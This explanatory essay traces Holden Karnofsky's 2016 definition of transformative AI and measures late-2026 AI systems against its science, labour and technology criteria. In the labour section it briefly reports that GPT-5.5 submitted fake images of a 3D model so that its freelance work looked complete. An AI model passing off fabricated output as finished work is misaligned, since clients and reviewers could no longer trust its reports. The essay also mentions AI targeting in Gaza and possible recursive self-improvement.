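# Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI and the reasons for it

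## How Open Philanthropy came to need the term in 2016

Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-making organisation, defined transformative artificial intelligence (AI) in a blog post dated 6 May 2016. He defined it, roughly, as possible future AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Better-known terms of the time, such as artificial general intelligence, were defined by comparing a machine's abilities with a human's. Karnofsky's definition is based on the effect on the world, so a system could meet it while lacking many abilities that people have.

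Karnofsky needed a definition because Open Philanthropy was about to devote a good deal of its senior staff's time to the risks of a technology that did not exist yet. He had to explain which technology he meant and why he thought it might arrive soon enough to matter.

### The funder and its decision

Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist. According to the Wikipedia article *Open Philanthropy*, the couple started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011, and it partnered with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky had founded with Elie Hassenfeld. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and is now called Coefficient Giving. The grants it recommended grew from under $20 million in 2015 to over $100 million in 2016, the year Karnofsky wrote his definition.

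Staff compared causes on three criteria: importance (how many people a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how far existing work falls short of what would be useful) and tractability (whether effort now is likely to achieve anything). Under a policy it called hits-based giving, which it explained in a post of 4 April 2016, Open Philanthropy was willing to back work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough, on the theory that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a 2017 study that grew out of his research for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser gave the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the Green Revolution in agriculture as the kind of success that can make up for many failures.

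On 29 April 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that potential risks from advanced AI would be a major priority for the year. He set targets of at least $10 million in grants for each of biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but set no such target for AI. Instead, he assigned Daniel Dewey to AI full-time and committed significant time from himself and his colleague Nick Beckstead. Karnofsky and Beckstead were both generalists, so the plan left less capacity for choosing other causes, which Karnofsky acknowledged and accepted. He promised to make the case for prioritizing AI in later posts.

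Two of them appeared a week later, on the same day. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky defined transformative AI and estimated when it might come, but left the risks aside. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, at 10% or more. He was moderately confident in that estimate, and highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. Readers had to take much of this on trust because, as Karnofsky admitted, his view came from many undocumented conversations, above all with three early-career researchers who were also his friends: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt.

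Karnofsky argued for the priority in the other post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He expected AI to do good on the whole, but thought transformative AI could be catastrophic in the hands of authoritarians or terrorists, or through an accident in which a highly capable system pursued a badly specified goal. He thought most of the cause's importance came from this possibility rather than from nearer developments such as self-driving cars. He considered the cause neglected because few organisations worked on it and few of their staff had experience in mainstream machine learning.

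Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation about the cause. He used to think that by the time transformative AI arrived, the methods for building it would have changed so much that today's safety research would be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because conversations persuaded him that there were technical problems worth working on now, and partly because of the forecast. If there was a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, research on current methods had a better chance of still applying. The 10% figure therefore supported two of the three criteria, and the definition of transformative AI determined what that figure was a probability of. Karnofsky wrote that without the forecast, the cause would probably still have been a focus area, but not such a high priority.

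### Karnofsky's earlier doubts

Karnofsky had been a prominent sceptic. In 2007 he met people from what became the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. They introduced him to the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with AI risk, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2012 he published a long critique of the institute. It had few endorsements from people with relevant expertise, and its staff seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an "agent" pursuing goals, when it might be a "tool" that people use. He guessed that computer scientists had good counterarguments and had not bothered to engage.

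Later in 2016, he explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* why he gave up that guess. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he came to think that researchers in the field were mostly uninterested in the question but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. He was not convinced by the criticisms of philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and none of the AI researchers he read used his own tool argument. A conference on AI risk then settled the matter for him. By early 2015 he had concluded that no academic field naturally specialized in these risks, so the silence of experts was weak evidence. During 2015 he also changed his mind about how soon transformative AI might come.

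Karnofsky kept one of his old objections after the change. Many of the institute's supporters had told him that its goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation. Philosophers call this type of argument "Pascal's mugging", and Karnofsky rejected it in 2012 (as did the institute itself, he noted). In the first May 2016 post he distinguished his forecast from such arguments. His figure of 10% was in the range where he felt able to tell one probability from another, and he could name findings that would have lowered his estimate. That defence works only if what he was forecasting is reasonably definite, which is a good reason to define it before giving a number.

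### The terms already in use

Nine months earlier, Open Philanthropy's staff had described future AI differently. In GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview of the same cause with the same main title as the later post, they envisioned systems that could do "many or even all of the cognitive tasks" that people do. Whether a system fits this capability-based description depends on what it can do compared with humans.

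The overview also contains a passage that sits awkwardly with this description. GiveWell staff pointed out that a narrower AI might simply analyse scientific papers and propose further experiments, with no skill at strategy or persuasion. Such systems might change the world, and the nature of the risks, before anyone built a fully general one. A very similar system turns up in the definitional post of 2016, as an example of AI that could be transformative without fitting any of the standard terms. Karnofsky quoted definitions of three:

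- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in Wikipedia's wording at the time, is the intelligence of a hypothetical machine able to "successfully perform any intellectual task that a human being can".
- Superintelligence is Bostrom's term for an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".
- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a system able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". It comes from a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Bostrom.

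These three differ widely in how hard they would be to achieve. A system could do most jobs as well as an ordinary worker and still fall well short of superintelligence. But all three require a broad range of abilities, and Karnofsky wanted a term that was mostly less restrictive than any of them.

Among the leading researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose answers Karnofsky found most useful, the median date for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He thought HLMI would mostly be harder to achieve than transformative AI, so he could treat those dates as support for his own forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He did not rely on them much, because he suspected that the respondents had answered off the cuff and that people willing to answer such questions might be unusually enthusiastic about AI.

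### How big the two revolutions were

The agricultural revolution, the change from hunting and gathering to farming, began about 10,000 years ago. The industrial revolution took place in Britain from roughly 1760 to 1830, and industry then spread across much of the world. To measure how much life changed around the industrial revolution, Muehlhauser charted life expectancy, income, extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity and democracy from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE. He found that all of them turn sharply upward shortly after 1800.

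Average life expectancy, by his estimate, stayed between about 25 and 30 years throughout the pre-industrial era. By 2000 it was some 36 years above its pre-industrial high. World output per head, in 1990 international dollars, hovered between about 90 and 200 until 1800; it was 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000. Nothing else in recorded history comes close. The Black Death killed nearly 10% of the world's people, by Muehlhauser's reckoning, and still did not change the long-run trend. A universal cure for cancer would add less than three years to American life expectancy. (Muehlhauser published the study as a personal project, and he thought it quite plausible that industrialisation was not the primary cause of all these changes.)

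He named the agricultural revolution as the best candidate for a change of similar size, but had too little data on well-being to compare the two. Estimates of economic growth go back further. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) models the history of the world economy as a series of "growth modes", long periods each with its own steady growth rate. In his preferred model, the hunter-gatherer economy doubled every 224,000 years and the farming economy every 909 years, about 250 times as fast. The industrial economy has a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the world economy as a whole was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote because, he argued, the transition to industry was still under way.

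These figures are less certain than they look. Hanson and Muehlhauser both relied on the economic historian Bradford DeLong, who calculated early output from population estimates by assuming that consumption per head had long been roughly constant. Some of the flatness before 1800 therefore comes from that assumption. This hardly matters for the industrial revolution, because the later rise is so large. It matters more for the agricultural revolution, where Hanson mainly measured population growth, which is not evidence that people's lives got better.

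### Was the term new, and was the comparison?

Karnofsky called transformative AI "our term". He did not use the phrase in his plan of 29 April 2016, where he wrote of "advanced artificial intelligence", but it is central to both posts a week later. In 2017, Muehlhauser credited him with introducing this use of "transformative". This is decent evidence that Karnofsky gave the phrase its present meaning, though others had probably put the two words together before, since people call all sorts of technology transformative. Muehlhauser thought the word less than ideal, partly because most people use it for much smaller changes.

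The comparison with the two revolutions is older than Karnofsky's definition. In his growth-modes paper, Hanson asked whether the economy might jump again, and calculated that if the next jump resembled the earlier ones, the new doubling time would be one to three weeks. Mike Treder (2005) reported in *Next Big Thing* that Hanson considered robotics, artificial intelligence and machines replacing human labour probable drivers of the next wave.

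Hanson made the link explicit in June 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He expected a break "more dramatic than those brought on by the agricultural and industrial revolutions", and thought that human-level machine intelligence could produce it. He argued that an invention that improves one small sector cannot speed up the whole economy by much, but about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a machine that could replace human labour would affect nearly everything. The magazine was partly responsible for the bold opening. Hanson's last submitted draft, which he reproduced on his blog, said only that such a break "may" come and that it would be "just as dramatic" as the other two.

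On the second page of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom cited Hanson's doubling times and observed that another transition of similar size would leave the world economy doubling about every two weeks. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release and took a definition from it, so the comparison may have reached him that way, though his 2016 post presents the two revolutions simply as the events that come to mind when he looks for the most significant developments in history. Later, in *A note on historical economic growth* on his blog Cold Takes, he described Hanson's paper as the main attempt he knew of to explore whether a still faster growth mode is possible. Hanson had used the two revolutions to predict how fast an economy might grow after the next such change, while Karnofsky used them as the standard AI has to meet to count as transformative.

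## The two definitions and how AI in 2026 measures against them

Karnofsky defined transformative AI twice in the first May 2016 post. Under his rough definition, AI is transformative if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" either the agricultural revolution or the industrial one.

To precipitate something is to bring it about, usually sooner or more suddenly than it would otherwise have come. AI can do this indirectly. Karnofsky described how AI might outperform people in so many jobs that the economy changed, or contribute so much to science or engineering that some other powerful technology arrived early. The change has to happen, so a system that could have transformed the world but that its owners kept switched off would not qualify.

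Karnofsky did not define "transition", but he chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions because he thought both had made "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization". His list of other developments that might in principle be transformative includes pandemics and extreme climate change as well as cheap, clean energy, so the change could be for the worse. It could also be slow, since farming took thousands of years to spread.

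The words "comparable to (or more significant than)" set a minimum size. Karnofsky did not specify how to measure it, but he introduced the definition while discussing the importance of causes, so Open Philanthropy's criterion of importance is probably the best guide. He was looking for something larger than the biggest changes to US policy that Open Philanthropy had discussed, which were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

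### The detailed definition

Karnofsky acknowledged that the rough definition left "a great deal of room for judgment", so he added a more detailed one. Under the detailed definition, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- Science: AI systems could do everything that human scientists would need to do, without human help, to develop some other technology, and people eventually come to see that technology as the main driver of a transition as big as the two revolutions.
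- Labour: AI systems could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or the tasks that earned over half of the world's wages, without human help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- AI-centred technology: surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

The science description requires both an ability and an outcome. The AI must be able to do the research alone, but it doesn't have to work alone. Karnofsky pointed out that such AI might get there faster by working with people, and he would still count it. He included the condition to separate such systems from the AI of 2016, which plainly could not do research alone. The outcome must actually happen, and a technology may take decades to change the world and be recognized for it. So nobody could confirm that AI fits this description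 when it first shows the ability, though we can rule it out as long as AI still needs human scientists. The technology must also be something other than AI, so AI that only speeds up AI research does not fit.

The labour description concerns only what AI can do and at what cost, so a system could fit it on the day its developers finished it, before any employer had used it. Karnofsky thought such a system would probably be enough to transform the economy. He also expected it to be far better than people in some fields, and so to fit one of the other descriptions too. The 2016 date keeps the standard fixed. Without it, AI might never be able to do most of the jobs that existed at any given time, because people might keep moving into new kinds of work as machines took over the old kinds.

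The description of AI-centred technology concerns only the outcome. It requires no particular level of ability, sets no limit on cost, and allows people to be involved at every stage. Anything that fits it will almost automatically also meet the rough definition.

Because the list is mixed in this way, AI could meet one definition without meeting the other. Karnofsky noted this possibility but gave no examples. AI that could do most jobs but that governments banned would meet the detailed definition but not the rough one. The AI that Karnofsky imagined analysing papers and designing experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. If people still had to carry out the experiments, this AI would meet the rough definition, but it would not fit the detailed definition's science description and might not fit the other descriptions. Karnofsky thought that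 anything meeting the detailed definition would "quite likely" meet the rough one.

He used the detailed definition in the rest of the post wherever the extra detail helped, so his forecast of at least a 10% chance by 2036 is best read as the chance that AI will fit at least one of the three descriptions. He also wanted it to help people judge for themselves later whether transformative AI had arrived. December 2026 is just past the middle of his 20-year forecast.

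### Can AI do science without scientists?

In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, the company's newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. It also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

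These results are remarkable, but mathematics is unusually easy to do without human scientists because it needs no laboratory and a computer can often check the answer. Most of the technologies that Karnofsky thought might be transformative, such as the ability to modify the human body and radically better manufacturing, would require extensive physical experiments. A theorem is also not a technology, although it may help someone develop one.

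The most detailed evidence on AI as a researcher comes from AI research. This evidence cannot satisfy the science description, which requires a technology other than AI, but it shows how much of a scientist's job AI can do. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The figure is doubling about every 3.6 months.

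Models do worse when the task calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are getting better at designing evaluations, though. METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

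The situation is similar in AI companies' own research. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and intends that system to work under human supervision too.

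OpenAI published more figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The results were uneven, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

That is far from METR's 27 hours. Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Naam used models' benchmark scores to estimate the length of task they should complete 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times the task length OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times the length Google found in its own. Naam also responded to several objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies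 and that some of the tasks may be impossible. If many of the tasks are impossible, the companies' figures understate what AI can do. The figures are still the better guide to the science description because they come from real research, where nobody has tidied up the problem first.

Anthropic may be ahead. METR studied the company from the inside and estimated that its AI capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz concluded that "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI) might be less than a year away. This is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence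 METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even on METR's estimate, Anthropic has sped up its research but still needs its researchers, so AI in December 2026 does not fit the science description. No technology developed with AI's help has yet received credit for a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Given the pace of progress, AI could gain the missing abilities soon, but credit for such a transition would take longer.

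### Can AI do most of the world's work?

The labour description is easier to measure. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests whether AI agents can complete paid freelance projects from start to finish. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes the index's 240 projects, which came from freelancers on Upwork in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

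In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, and its successor Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, according to Anthropic. Part of the improvement up to July came from how the evaluators set up the agents. They added a second AI agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes, and gave Fable 5 a larger budget than its rivals.

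The July results also give a rough idea of cost. The 240 projects were worth a little over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each one. Most of its attempts failed, so if it had used its whole budget every time, each acceptable piece of work would have cost about $930, more than the average human price. With a success rate of 41.3%, the same budget would bring that cost down to about $360.

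A client would also have to find out which projects had succeeded. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI to judge the work, the AI judges overestimated the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost threefold. On one modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its 3D model, and a reviewer could detect this only by opening the model. The labour description requires AI to work "unaided", and work that an expert has to check this carefully only partly meets that condition.

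Results in other kinds of office work vary. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take professionals several hours. The best model on the company's leaderboard, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, scores 75.5%. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities.

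All of this is work at a computer, but much of the world's work is farming, building, cooking, cleaning, driving and looking after people. AI would need capable robots to do most of these jobs. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had made "substantial progress on robotics evaluations", but doing well in evaluations is very different from picking fruit or caring for a patient all day for the same price as a person.

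Karnofsky's offer of a choice between jobs and wages matters here because pay is so unequal. The International Labour Organization estimated in *The Global Labour Income Share and Distribution* (2019) that the best-paid 10% of workers received 48.9% of all pay in 2017, while the worst-paid 50% received 6.4%. AI could therefore account for half of the world's wages by doing the work of little more than the best-paid tenth of workers. To do most of the jobs, it would also have to do a great deal of low-paid work.

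Cost makes the jobs test even harder to meet. On those figures, workers in the bottom half earn on average about an eighth of the worldwide mean, so a machine would have to be extremely cheap to compete with them. Price is already an obstacle in richer economies. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2".

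The wage test also covers work outside offices. The best-paid tenth of the world's workers includes many nurses, electricians and lorry drivers in rich countries, as well as lawyers and bankers, so AI that could do only computer work might still fall short of half of all wages. On present evidence, AI meets neither test, because its best agents still fail on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which are all computer work. AI is much closer to meeting the wage test than the jobs test, and if its success rate keeps rising as it did in 2026, it could meet the wage test well before 2036.

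### Has AI already started a transition?

The remaining description covers AI-centred technology that drives a transition directly. One of Karnofsky's examples was AI that greatly expanded surveillance by reducing the human labour needed to interpret large amounts of data. He thought that whether this counted as transformative would depend on how it developed.

Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (+972 Magazine, 2024) reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The army denied using AI to identify militants. If the report is right, AI did in bulk what intelligence officers used to do person by person, with deadly results. This resembles what the description covers, but it changed how one army chose its targets, and the description requires a change in civilisation as a whole. AI surveillance and weapons could change civilisation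 that much, for example by making a dictatorship impossible to overthrow, but they have not yet done so.

Karnofsky's wording also covers any "other AI-centric technology", which could include the general-purpose models that now write software and prove theorems. To meet this description, those models would have to do almost the same thing that the rough definition requires, which is to bring about a transition as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

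Economic growth shows no sign of a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In Hanson's model, each of those revolutions eventually made the economy double more than 100 times as fast as before. The International Monetary Fund estimated that the world economy grew by about 3.3% in 2024. At that rate it would double in about 21 years, longer than the 15 years Hanson gave in 1998. The 2024 figure predates the most capable models, but in November 2026 Kan and colleagues still described AI's impact as "nowhere near evenly distributed across the economy".

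A revolution can take a long time to show up in growth figures, though. The industrial revolution began in Britain in about 1760, yet in Muehlhauser's data, world output per head was still within its old range in 1800, so someone who looked only at those figures would have missed it for 40 years. The AI of 2026 may likewise have already set off a transition that historians will one day date from about now. If so, the rough definition already applies, but nobody can show that yet. The labour description avoids this delay, because researchers can test what AI can do, and at what cost, before the economy has had time to change.

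## Why Karnofsky defined AI by its impact

Karnofsky sorted AI by its effects mainly because he was a grant-maker comparing causes, although a definition based on ability alone would have been easier to check. He wanted to classify future AI in a way that followed Open Philanthropy's criterion of importance, which is how many people an issue affects and how deeply. He put aside debates with no bearing on that criterion, such as whether an AI system might one day have human-like consciousness or emotions.

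Leaving consciousness out of the definition is sensible for most purposes, because a machine that takes over half the world's work affects just as many people whether or not it feels anything. Consciousness would matter, though, if AI systems themselves could suffer. Open Philanthropy was already funding farm animal welfare, so its staff cared about more than human beings, and by their own standard a large population of suffering machines would be a serious problem. Karnofsky did not discuss this. His definition could omit the question because it only had to pick out AI that changes civilisation, but a full account of what is at stake would need to address it.

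Hits-based giving also led Karnofsky to ask how large a cause's effects could be at most. He thought it was sometimes right to look beyond even the largest US policy reforms and ask whether anything in the cause could compare with the most significant developments in history. He expected that nothing in most of Open Philanthropy's causes could, but he thought there was a serious possibility that something in AI could.

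A reform worth $500 billion a year would have added less than 3% to the American economy of 2016, whereas world output per head rose more than thirtyfold between 1800 and 2000, according to Muehlhauser's figures. In the second May 2016 post, Karnofsky argued that the higher stakes more than made up for the low odds of transformative AI arriving within 20 years. A 10% chance divides the expected value by ten, but the stakes were plausibly more than ten times as high.

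A donor needs to know how much difference a grant can make, and the size of an event doesn't establish that. If the industrial revolution would have gone the same way regardless of donations, a philanthropist in 1760 should have spent the money on something else. Karnofsky partly answered this concern by saying he could think of no equally likely development with as wide a gap between its best and worst outcomes as transformative AI.

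Defining AI by its impact also let Karnofsky compare it with things that have no abilities, such as cheap energy, pandemics and shifts in culture. He could not have done this with a term like HLMI, which is defined by ability. He thought few of these things were much more likely than transformative AI over the next 20 years, with pandemics the main exception. The comparison is rough because he had not investigated many of them to his satisfaction.

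### AI that excels at only a few things

Karnofsky wanted the definition to include AI that outperforms people in a few fields but is limited in others. His examples included AI surveillance and AI that analyses papers and designs experiments. He thought the latter might speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. He also thought the benefits and risks of these narrower systems could differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve a funder's attention.

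A government that could use AI to watch everybody all the time would be dangerous even if the AI could do nothing else, and people worried only about superintelligence might not anticipate this danger. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) raises a similar objection to the older terms, which imply that human-like or sufficiently general systems deserve most of the concern.

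AI's abilities could also be expected to develop unevenly. In a study of AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser pointed out that by the time a machine matches people at the last occupation on some list, it will probably be vastly better than them at many of the others. Events in the past year support this. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, when the best AI agents were still failing at most ordinary freelance projects. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by 2040.

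AI that excels at only one thing may not transform the world. Hanson's argument about inventions that improve only one small sector applies to AI that can do little except prove theorems. AI that can do science as a whole is a better candidate, because scientific results feed into every sector, but laboratories and factories would have to keep up with it. Karnofsky was right to leave room for narrow AI in his definition, but it is much less clear how likely narrow AI is to have effects on that scale.

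### How the term relates to AGI, superintelligence and HLMI

Karnofsky intended "transformative AI" to be "for the most part" a less restrictive term than AGI, superintelligence or HLMI. He reasoned that AI that met any of those definitions would probably be able to do most of the world's work, and so would fit the labour description in his detailed definition. It would probably bring about a transition too. But AI could also transform the world through a few fields without matching any of the three terms.

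He gave one exception in a footnote on Open Philanthropy's website. A superintelligence, AGI or HLMI might fail the detailed definition if it cost more than employing people. He called this "a fairly minor discrepancy" because computing tends to get cheaper quickly.

The cost of running the AI is minor in the long run, but perhaps not over 20 years. Müller and Bostrom's full report of their survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), set no limit on the cost of HLMI. When Muehlhauser tried to make the idea more precise, he allowed a machine to cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker it replaced. Suppose a machine built in 2016 started at that limit and its running cost halved every two years. It would take about 27 years to match the cost of a human worker, which is too late for the 2036 deadline. If the cost halved every year, it would take about 13 years.

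Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) treated cost as a central obstacle in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry in an Open Philanthropy contest about AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They considered this a much higher bar than even superhuman AGI that was expensive to run. Karnofsky's labour description has a similar cost condition but is easier to meet, since the AI only has to do the tasks that make up most jobs or half of all wages.

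Karnofsky did not mention two other gaps. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged in hindsight that they should perhaps have specified whether "most human professions" meant most of the professions that exist or the ones most people work in. If a few occupations employ most of the world's workers, a machine could do most professions and still be unable to do most jobs. The second gap is that AGI, in the wording Karnofsky quoted, covers only intellectual tasks, so it might be unable to do physical work such as construction. This gap probably matters less, because AI that could do any intellectual task could do much of a scientist's job and might fit the science description instead.

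### Many paths, and no required design

The breadth of the term also matters to the forecast. Karnofsky wrote that the many possible paths to transformative AI were important to his views on timing, and that some of them did not require AI to replicate most of what a human brain does.

Karnofsky openly argued against requiring AI to be human-like or general. His indifference to how AI works inside is mostly an inference from his point about many paths, and from the fact that neither of his definitions mentions neural networks, logic or any other method. Muehlhauser (2015) had been more explicit seven months earlier, when he wrote that Open Philanthropy was mostly interested in "what machines can do, not how they do it". That is a good argument for leaving mechanism out of a definition, but it does not favour an impact-based definition over a capability-based one, because the definitions of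 AGI, superintelligence and HLMI also leave mechanism out.

Experts disagreed so much about methods that naming one in the definition would have been a mistake. Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and let them choose several. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, while 39.6% chose artificial neural networks and 32.5% chose methods that were still completely unknown. Nobody in the group of leading researchers chose whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), but 46% of the respondents from AGI conferences did.

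Having several possible paths to transformative AI can raise the estimated chance of reaching it. Suppose there are three paths, each with a 4% chance of success by 2036. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.96³, or about 88.5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 11.5%. If they are fully correlated, so that all succeed or all fail, that chance is only 4%.

Karnofsky's reasoning suggests that the routes to transformative AI are more correlated than independent. He thought that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, which was behind most of the recent progress) might allow AI to outperform people in many fields. Such breakthroughs would open most of the routes at about the same time, and without them most might stay closed. He was unsure whether AI would advance this way or through many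 specialised insights, which would make the routes more independent but probably make each one harder. In either case, three routes add less to the probability of transformative AI than three independent chances would. The broad definition still helps the forecast because AI would need to master only enough to have the required effect.

Unlike Karnofsky, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed steps that all had to happen and multiplied their probabilities. The product shrinks quickly. If five steps are each 40% likely, given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is about 1%. This method suits their target, which is much more demanding than Karnofsky's. Under his definition, fewer steps are common to all routes, although each route still has steps of its own, and he did not estimate them one by one.

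### What the 10% forecast rested on

Karnofsky could use the HLMI survey as support only if transformative AI was easier to achieve than HLMI. The cost exception weakens this assumption, because the experts could imagine a machine that no employer could afford.

The survey provided limited evidence. Muehlhauser preferred its "TOP100" group, the 100 most-cited living AI researchers, because other surveys had mostly asked people outside AI, surveyed enthusiasts for high-level machine intelligence, or chosen their respondents by no objective standard. But only 29 of the 100 replied, and Müller and Bostrom had told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Müller and Bostrom also left answers of "never" out of their averages. Only two of the 170 respondents in all groups answered "never" for a 10% chance, so the omission hardly affects that date, but 28 did so for a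 90% chance.

Karnofsky's forecast held up reasonably well against later surveys. In 2021, Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today* reported that an expert survey implied about a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2036. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, giving later forecasters far more opinion to work with than Karnofsky had.

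Karnofsky also looked at trends in computing power but found them little help in forecasting AI. The usual method is to estimate how much computation a human brain does and work out when a computer will match it at a reasonable price. One estimate Muehlhauser collected implied that this much computing power was already available for about $3 an hour, while another put the date of a match between 2042 and 2087. Most of the AI scientists Karnofsky had talked to expected software, not computing power, to be the bottleneck.

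Karnofsky gave the most weight to his technical advisers. Amodei and Olah worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford. With three other early-career researchers, they listed "core open problems", types of reasoning that people can do and AI could not yet reproduce. According to Karnofsky, none clearly required many major breakthroughs or decades of trial and error, and many might have overlapping solutions. Taken together, the researchers' estimates pointed to at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

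Recent progress supported the forecast. In the ImageNet competition, in which programs identify what is in a photograph, the best error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human. Deep learning had also reached human-like scores on many Atari games without special tuning for each game. This was evidence that one method could work in many fields, the assumption the forecast most depended on.

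Outsiders could not check the list, because the researchers had not published it. Karnofsky's worry about over-enthusiastic survey respondents also applies to six young researchers who had agreed to spend months on the question. He did look for critics. Open Philanthropy requested 35 conversations with researchers it did not already know well and held 25, but Karnofsky noted that a few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined. His 10% is best read as an informed judgement, and as a minimum, since he wrote "at least". Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, restated it as a chance of more than 10% by 2036, keeping the date fixed so that transformative AI would not always be 20 years away.

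### Two precedents in 10,000 years

Some people told Karnofsky that a claim this extreme needs extraordinary evidence. He accepted a fairly high burden of proof, but thought it wrong to dismiss such a transition as unprecedented, because the agricultural and industrial revolutions had both happened within about the last 10,000 years, the industrial revolution within the last 300.

The agricultural and industrial revolutions refute the claim that such a change has never happened. The probability they imply for another one depends on how one counts. Two in 10,000 years is one every 5,000, or a 0.4% chance in a 20-year period. Even that is generous, because the count starts with the first revolution and leaves out the much longer time before it. Karnofsky's better argument was that each revolution sped up innovation and so arguably made another more likely.

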